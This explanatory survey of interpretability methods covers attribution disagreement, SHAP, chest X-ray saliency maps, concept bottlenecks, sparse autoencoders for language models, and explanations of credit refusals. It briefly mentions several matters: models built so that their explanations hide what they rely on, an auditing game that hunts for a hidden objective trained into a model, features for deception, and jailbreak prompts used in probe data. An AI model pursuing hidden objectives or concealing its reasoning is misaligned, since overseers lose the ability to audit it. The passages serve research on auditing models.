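Different attribution methods often give different answers for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured this for LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. They compared how the methods ranked the inputs to a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS data. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

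The disagreement was worse for a network that sorts news articles by topic. When two methods each listed the 11 most important words, usually fewer than 10% appeared in the same position on both lists. Results for images depended on whether the methods scored patches or pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

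Part of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby points, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The first two measure the effect of a small change, while the others also account for the input's distance from a reference value. If an input has a steep slope but is close to its reference value, only the first pair will rank it highly. But Krishna and colleagues found that data scientists had no established way to decide which method to trust.

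*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more often, but two methods can agree and both mislead. Developers can also deliberately build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on.

### Questions that Shapley values can answer

Some of these problems disappear when the question is narrow enough. Scientists often average the size of an input's SHAP values over all their cases and drop the input if the average is close to zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show that this can be unsafe. They constructed a model with two inputs whose paired values all lie on a ring. The first input has a SHAP value of exactly zero at every point on the ring, yet the model's predictions clearly depend on it. This is possible because independent replacement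 runs the model on points off the ring, where its predictions can be chosen to make the effects cancel.

A simple remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. This breaks the links between inputs and spreads the cases over the points off the ring as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if an input's average SHAP value is still close to zero on the shuffled data, removing that input will have little effect on the predictions there. The proof also covers Kernel SHAP, however poorly it approximates the exact values. It concerns only the model's use of its inputs, not their importance in the real world.

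SHAP can also divide up a model's error instead of its prediction, to show which inputs are making the model worse. Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that uses 2,185 inputs to predict how long a hospital procedure will take. They had records of 147,000 operations and other procedures. They trained the model on the first year of records, then ran it on the next three years as if the hospital had been using it.

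They first deliberately introduced a fault by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the share of the error due to the room 6 input changed abruptly on the date of the swap. The same charts then revealed an unknown fault. The error due to the general anaesthesia input rose sharply for a short time soon after the training year. The researchers traced this to a temporary configuration problem in the electronic records, which had affected some procedures.

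Another chart showed that an input for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, improved the predictions at first but gradually became less useful and eventually made them worse. New technology and staffing had changed how long it took to treat the condition, so what the model had learned in the first year no longer applied.

In each case, people still had to find the cause after SHAP showed them where to look. Lundberg and colleagues compared their charts only with the model's total error. They did not test whether SHAP finds faults that a hospital would miss if it used the simpler check of tracking the average error separately for each operating room or type of anaesthesia.

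## Heat maps for chest X-rays

A list of attributions for the 50,000 pixels of an X-ray would be too long to read, so researchers colour each pixel by its attribution and lay the result over the image as a heat map, also called a saliency map. Radiologists can use these maps to check whether a neural network reported pneumonia because of a cloudy patch in the lung or because of something incidental, such as the marker that a hospital places on its films.

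Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found strong evidence that a network used incidental signals to detect pneumonia. They trained it on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone. Much of its apparent skill came from telling NIH and Mount Sinai images apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861.

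To check this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When both sources had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

Another network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But covering the token would not have hidden the hospital. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image as coming from NIH with at least 95% certainty.

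### How to compute a heat map

The simplest map uses the gradient of the network's score S for a disease. For each pixel xi, a program calculates

∂S / ∂xi

which is how steeply the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient is 2. The program works backwards through the network from the score to the pixels and gets all the gradients in one pass. The resulting maps look speckled. A variant called Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back, which gives much cleaner pictures.

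Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, works with larger regions. The late layers of an image network produce a set of coarse grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last such layer and calculates the gradient of S with respect to every cell. The average gradient over grid k is that grid's weight, αk. The heat at row i and column j is then

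Hij = max(0, Σ αk Akij)

where Akij is the value of grid k in that cell. Taking the maximum with zero removes regions that count against the disease. Finally, the program enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray.

Here is an invented example with four regions and three patterns, whose weights are 0.5, 1 and −0.5.

| Region | Cloudy patch (0.5) | Metal edge (1) | Clear lung (−0.5) | Weighted sum | Heat |
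|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Lower left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The map is hottest in the upper left, where the metal marker is, so a radiologist would have reason to distrust the prediction. But the map does not show what patterns the network detected in each region, so the radiologist has to guess. The map is also blurry, because a network like the one Zech and colleagues used reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, and each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide.

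### Scrambling the network

A heat map may have little to do with the network, even if it convincingly highlights the lungs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recalculating the maps. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change.

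Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using a trained model. A method that gives the same map for a trained network and a random one cannot show whether the trained network learned to use a hospital marker.

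The Integrated Gradients maps were harder to judge. The outline of a bird stayed visible after scrambling, but the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the prediction was lost, so someone looking only at the shape would have missed the difference.

Later work found weaknesses in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that a map of random noise gets an excellent score, because noise never resembles the original map. They also point out that scrambling only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a plain background, a faithful map will not highlight it before or after scrambling, so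 the two maps should be somewhat similar.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's score fell. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation was more faithful than the plain gradient, the reverse of the scrambling result.

These objections are reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, the practice Binder and colleagues criticise. They accept that a good map should depend on the weights, and their point about intact lower layers does not justify a map that stays much the same when every layer is scrambled. The test is best treated as a minimum requirement, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) does. Since noise can pass it, Grad-CAM's pass is only weak evidence in its favour.

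### Do the maps find the disease?

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of X-rays as the reference, and three others marked the same images to set a human benchmark. A method scored a hit if the hottest point on its map fell inside the reference outline.

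Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% below the radiologists', and 65.9% below for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. It did better on some large findings. For collapsed lung tissue and for consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), its maps overlapped the reference outlines more than the radiologists' drawings did.

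A map with a low hit rate may still be faithful to the network. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's hottest point was on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong area, or the network may have used something else in the image, in which case a map that missed the device would be correct. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

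Results with newer models vary widely. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, published in 2025, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to its core. For *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 maps of correctly classified images. Ninety-three focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, and nine showed heat on visible artefacts. Those nine are the most useful to a hospital, because they may reveal that the model uses a shortcut that would fail elsewhere.

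### Signals that nobody suspects

A radiologist who already suspects that a network relies on a marker can check whether the heat map highlights it, but discovering a signal nobody has thought of is harder. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately planted such signals in networks. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all prepubertal children, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag to other children's X-rays changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also planted a striped pattern and a slight blur in the background.

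They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. The maps highlighted the tag on X-rays that had one. On X-rays without a tag, they gave no clear sign that anything was wrong with the network, and they did not reliably reveal the blur on any image. Maps of sound networks also highlighted the tag, even though those networks ignored it. Heat on a marker is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the network relies on the marker. A better check, in line with Bilodeau and colleagues' advice, is to erase the marker and run the model again.

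Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. The table gives the median answers for faulty models, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Not warned about possible signals | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
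| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Heat maps made people doubt the model more, but only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a pattern that the user specifies with example pictures, so they too require the user to suspect the right pattern. The participants were judging dogs, and radiologists might notice more on an X-ray. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some post hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown signals.

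Part of the difficulty is that some signals have no single location for a heat map to mark. At Mount Sinai, for example, the emergency department's scanners stored images with black and white reversed, which Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images. A network could separate emergency patients from ward patients perfectly, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

Generated images may reveal more than heat maps because they show the feature itself and not just its position. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) presents DiffChest, a program that explains its diagnoses with synthetic X-rays. A radiologist searched these for features that accompany a disease without being part of it, such as a catheter in a patient with pneumonia. Three radiologists then found the same features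 in a large proportion of the real X-rays. A person still has to recognise such features as irrelevant. Methods that remove shortcuts also usually need someone to identify the shortcuts first. *MIMM-X* (2025), for example, trains a network to keep disease separate from known factors such as sex and age, but leaves the discovery of unknown factors to future work.

### Radiologists with and without maps

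Heat maps could also help radiologists read X-rays more accurately, even if they do not expose shortcuts. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had radiologists look for lung lesions in 50 X-rays, seven of which contained one. All saw a model's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on images with and without lesions, was 83.8% with the map and 79.1% without it. The model alone reached 82.2%. Both groups found the same share of lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. Perhaps the map let radiologists check a suspicious spot and dismiss it.

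Other trials have been less favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Clinicians often said that heat maps increased their trust, but the best-designed studies rarely found that diagnoses improved. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. Only one study with a low risk of bias took place during real patient care. In that study, 45 emergency doctors received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses.

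Models can now also give their reasons in words. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists diagnosed most accurately when a language model showed step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that correct written explanations attached to an incorrect prediction led users to agree with it.

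### Building the reason into the model

Two kinds of network make the reason for a prediction part of the calculation. One is the concept bottleneck network, which first scores features that doctors have chosen, then predicts from those scores alone. For knee arthritis, the features might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and see how the prediction changes. However, somebody usually has to label these features in the training images.

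A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of stored training images and bases its prediction on the similarities. In 2021, Barnett and colleagues built one for mammograms. It compares the edge of a breast mass with examples of smooth, indistinct and spiky edges, and uses the result to estimate the risk of cancer. Radiologists already treat spiky edges as a warning sign. The network classified edge types at least as accurately as the other methods in the comparison.

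Early studies with clinicians are encouraging but mostly small. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in six hospitals in which 46 clinicians found concept-based explanations of ultrasound scans useful in about three-quarters of cases. Ten radiologists rated heat maps for prostate scans poorly. In a separate study, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with interactive concept-based explanations. But in a study of six clinicians, concept scores and prototypes also raised confidence in wrong predictions.

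A concept score can also carry information that its name does not suggest, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose a network gives "indistinct edge" a score of 0.81 on images from one hospital and 0.79 on similar images from another. A doctor reads both scores as "indistinct", but the final stage can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. If cancer is more common at the first hospital, the difference improves the prediction, so training both stages together encourages the network to produce it. The hospital's marker then affects the result through a score that appears to describe only the mass. Reducing every score to yes or no leaves much less room for leakage, but it can make the network less accurate, because the chosen concepts rarely include everything in the image that matters.

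## Sparse autoencoders: looking for concepts inside language models

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers use to look for the concepts a large language model has already learned. For a concept bottleneck network that reads knee X-rays, people choose the features in advance, such as bone spurs, but nobody could write such a list for a language model, which handles everything from poetry to computer code. The autoencoder represents the model's internal activity as a few active features out of thousands or millions, and people then try to work out what each feature means. Researchers hoped to use these features to follow how a model reaches an answer, control what it writes, and find dangerous tendencies before release.

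### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpreting these numbers one neuron at a time, by looking at the texts that make each neuron active, rarely works because most neurons respond to several unrelated things.

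The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Under this hypothesis, called superposition, a model represents each concept as a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons. Here is an invented model that fits three concepts into two neurons.

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1 | 0 |
| Coding error | 0 | 1 |
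| Sadness | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A text that expresses sadness with strength 5 sets the neurons to 3 and 4. Someone who looks only at the first neuron can't tell whether its value of 3 comes from sadness or from a bridge. A real model has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so its concepts interfere less than these two do.

### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder takes the activations x and calculates the strength of each feature i:

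fi(x) = max(0, wi · x + ci)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions di, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + Σ fi(x) di

Training adjusts the weights w and d and the constants b and c to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fi(x) ‖di‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖di‖, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

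In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder can rebuild the activations (3, 4) as sadness with strength 5, or as a bridge with strength 3 plus a coding error with strength 4. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 5λ for the first and 7λ for the second, so training favours sadness. The penalty reflects only an assumption about how the model works. If the text was about a coding error in software for a bridge, the autoencoder would describe it wrongly.

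The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of correctly identified features. If sadness is the only active feature, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2 rather than at the true value of 5. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues redesigned the encoder to deal with side effects of this penalty. Another version, JumpReLU, penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength, and sets any feature below a learned threshold to zero. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 language models.

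### Following one feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Earlier work at Anthropic had used a one-layer model, so nobody knew whether the method would work at this scale.

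One feature in the largest autoencoder responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To label a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly. Nearly all of this feature's strongest passages mentioned the bridge, while other bridges and tourist attractions activated it more weakly. Templeton and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). The strong activations matched the label well.

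That test shows that the bridge is present when the feature is strongly active, but not that the feature is active whenever the bridge is present. The second property is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased set of texts about the concept. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues used the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each of those languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

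Finally, they tested whether the feature affects what the model writes. To hold feature i at a chosen strength α, a program replaces the activations x with

x + (α − fi(x)) di

and lets the rest of the model continue from there. With the feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude started to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction clearly influences the output, but no ordinary text would produce such a value, so the experiment says less about what the feature normally does.

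A feature for coding errors passed a more informative set of tests. It responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model produced a false error message for correct code. When they turned it down on code with an error, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the error.

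These are hand-picked examples, so Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each one and used it to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. Most features also did not closely match any single neuron, since 82% of a random sample from the smallest autoencoder had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3.

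Average scores like these can make an autoencoder look more interpretable than it is. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described an extreme case in which most features represent particular pairs of words and are easy to label, but a few features that can't be interpreted do nearly all the reconstruction. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

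Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, power-seeking and bias, and warned against reading too much into them. A model needs to represent lying to understand a novel in which characters lie, whether or not the model itself ever lies.

### Tracing an answer through the model

A list of active features does not show how the model computes one feature from another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the autoencoder with a related network called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes input from the activations at one layer and helps reproduce the output of the neurons in that layer and all later ones. The researchers can then run the model with these features in place of the neurons.

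This replacement is far from exact. In a small model with 18 layers, the best version predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases, which excluded tokens that the original got wrong or that were very easy to predict. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add whatever correction makes the replacement match the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on. The outputs then agree by construction, so their agreement is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

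With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a connection weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. A program calculates these contributions for every pair and draws them as arrows in an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes 90% of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but it can still leave hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

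In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, another commercial model, using 30 million features. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

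Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model, which they could rerun on the same prompt as often as they liked. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The changed answers are the best evidence for the graph, because some of the effects on other features follow automatically from the way the researchers intervened.

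Another experiment showed Claude planning a rhyme. It had to write a second line to rhyme with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it wrote the first word of that line. Suppressing those features and turning on one for "green" changed the word at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published cases come from that successful quarter. Still, the two-step route to a state capital does not seem to be unique to Claude. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found a very similar one in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. *ADAG* also automates the grouping and labelling that people had done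 by hand. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of the attention patterns, which the first graphs had taken as given.

### Steering compared with asking

A user can make a model write about a subject by turning up a feature or by asking for it in the prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these two methods and several others in *AxBench*, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each model, from the published labels of the Gemma Scope features. This should have favoured the autoencoders, since every concept came from a feature they had learned.

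In the steering test, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any is zero. In the detection test, each method had to separate texts that contained a concept from texts that did not, including some that used a related word in another sense. The methods that needed examples had 144 per concept.

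| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
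| Autoencoder feature, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means takes the average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, trained to tell the two kinds of text apart. Both methods require much less computation than training an autoencoder, and they detected concepts far better than the labelled features did. The steering score for prompting rose from about 0.71 in the smaller model to about 1.07 in the larger one, while the score for the features stayed at about 0.16.

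Poor labels explain much of the failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to choose a feature, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed under another label. But a simple word count did about as well, and choosing features this way did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the steering result still understated how well sparse autoencoder features steer. They relabelled Gemma Scope features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active on posts with that tag and inactive on most other posts. On several of the sites, features chosen this way steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They remained worse than prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels.

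This is evidence for some features but not for the whole dictionary, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, while Wu and colleagues had sampled labels from the full list. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for commercial products, and call it "controlled damage" to the model, but they value it as a test of whether a label is right.

### Detecting harmful requests

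Smith and colleagues chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, which matters to companies running chatbots. They expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to do better on unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, which can use every detail of the activations. The limited probe should have less opportunity to rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

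The probes were trained on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only for a word count. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

The linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. No single feature could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features fit the training data and worked on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, where the researchers had expected it to do better. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

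*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. Features did better than other methods on a few of them, but adding features to a combination of standard methods brought no consistent gain. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising early results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough method for comparison. Smith and colleagues mention one exception, a study by Bricken and colleagues in which features had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology.

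After these results, Google DeepMind's team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say the probing experiment alone would not have been enough to justify this decision. Other groups had also found that using features to steer models or remove knowledge from them worked less well than simpler methods. The successes mostly involved narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing one kind of code. Smith and colleagues argue that if autoencoders were a great advance, it "should not be so hard" to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

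### Finding what nobody was looking for

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what somebody has already thought of. Supporters of autoencoders respond to the negative results by arguing that autoencoders can discover concepts nobody thought to look for, and Smith and colleagues found an example in their own project. One of the features that best separated their first harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this clue before the comparison, and its removal also helped the linear probe. They doubt they would have noticed it using linear probes alone, but Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in data by reading the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

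Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the conclusions drawn from the harmful-request experiment, arguing that even a perfect dictionary of the model's concepts might not make a probe with few features work better on new data. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent is the kind of concept a useful dictionary should contain. Smith and colleagues had also run a test that avoids Marks's objection. They trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations x̂, with no limit on the number of features. This probe's AUC on the new prompts was 0.048 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

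Marks thinks that discovery accounts for only about a third of interpretability's value, and that most of the value lies in controlling a model's reasoning when nobody has data that isolates the problem. Marks and colleagues worked with a classifier of biographies that relied on gender. They identified the gender features by reading their labels and removed them, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. A concept bottleneck could do the same if its builders had included gender among the concepts. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed.

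Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Sparse autoencoder features initially looked like the best tool, but Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. Only people with access to the training data can do this search.

There is some evidence of use outside such exercises. Orgad and colleagues want to judge interpretability by the actions it enables. They count Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude, along with some methods for editing models with sparse autoencoders, among the few projects with both a precise action and evidence that it worked. Most outside auditors could not repeat the Claude analysis, because the companies with the most capable models rarely share their weights.

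### How complete is the dictionary?

An auditor who finds no feature for a dangerous behaviour cannot conclude that the model has no such tendency. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them. They also found that rarer concepts need autoencoders with more features. Capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion working features. Their 34-million-feature autoencoder had only about 12 million, because the rest were never active in a large sample of text. However, a combination of other features can sometimes represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to identify New York City.

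The number of features also affects which concepts appear. The smallest of the three autoencoders had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The method doesn't determine which division is right. The sparsity penalty can also make a general feature unreliable, a problem called absorption. For example, a feature for bridges may fail to activate on the Golden Gate Bridge because a more specific feature is already active there and activating both would increase the penalty. A search using the general feature would then miss that bridge. Smith and colleagues say that a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, has substantially reduced absorption.

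To measure how many true features an autoencoder finds, researchers need data whose features they already know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated such data artificially, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but the result gives reason not to assume that a dictionary with readable labels is close to complete.

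One response is to expect less of autoencoders. Marks is content to treat them as an elaborate way of clustering activations, useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. Many others had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts that they could check for anything unsafe, and Marks agrees that they have good reason to be disappointed.

Google DeepMind has published a second collection of sparse autoencoders, Gemma Scope 2, which *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains autoencoders on chunks of text instead of single tokens. This could help with a weakness Wu and colleagues noticed in the Gemma Scope labels, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites recent work that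 uses features to select training data and build search systems.

More training data is unlikely to settle which features are real. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on a small open model and found that ten times as much data raised one measure of how well they preserve the model's predictions only from 0.972 to 0.977. The paper also concludes that autoencoders can score well on such measures without learning reproducible features. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose, which found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Two teams auditing the same model with equally good autoencoders could therefore get different lists of concepts.

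## Explaining a refused loan

Researchers can run a language model as often as they like, but a person refused credit because of an automated score usually gets only a letter. In one Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). When CK asked how D&B had arrived at the assessment, the firm replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her for insufficient creditworthiness.

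CK might have wanted to understand the refusal, contest it, or get a contract next time. To understand it, she would need to know which facts about her counted. To contest it, she would also need to know whether those facts were correct and whether D&B was allowed to use them. To get a contract next time, she would need to know what change she could make that would be enough.

### American law asks for the main reasons

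In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. The same right applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the "principal reason(s)". The lender has to name factors that the scoring system used, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see their relevance. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

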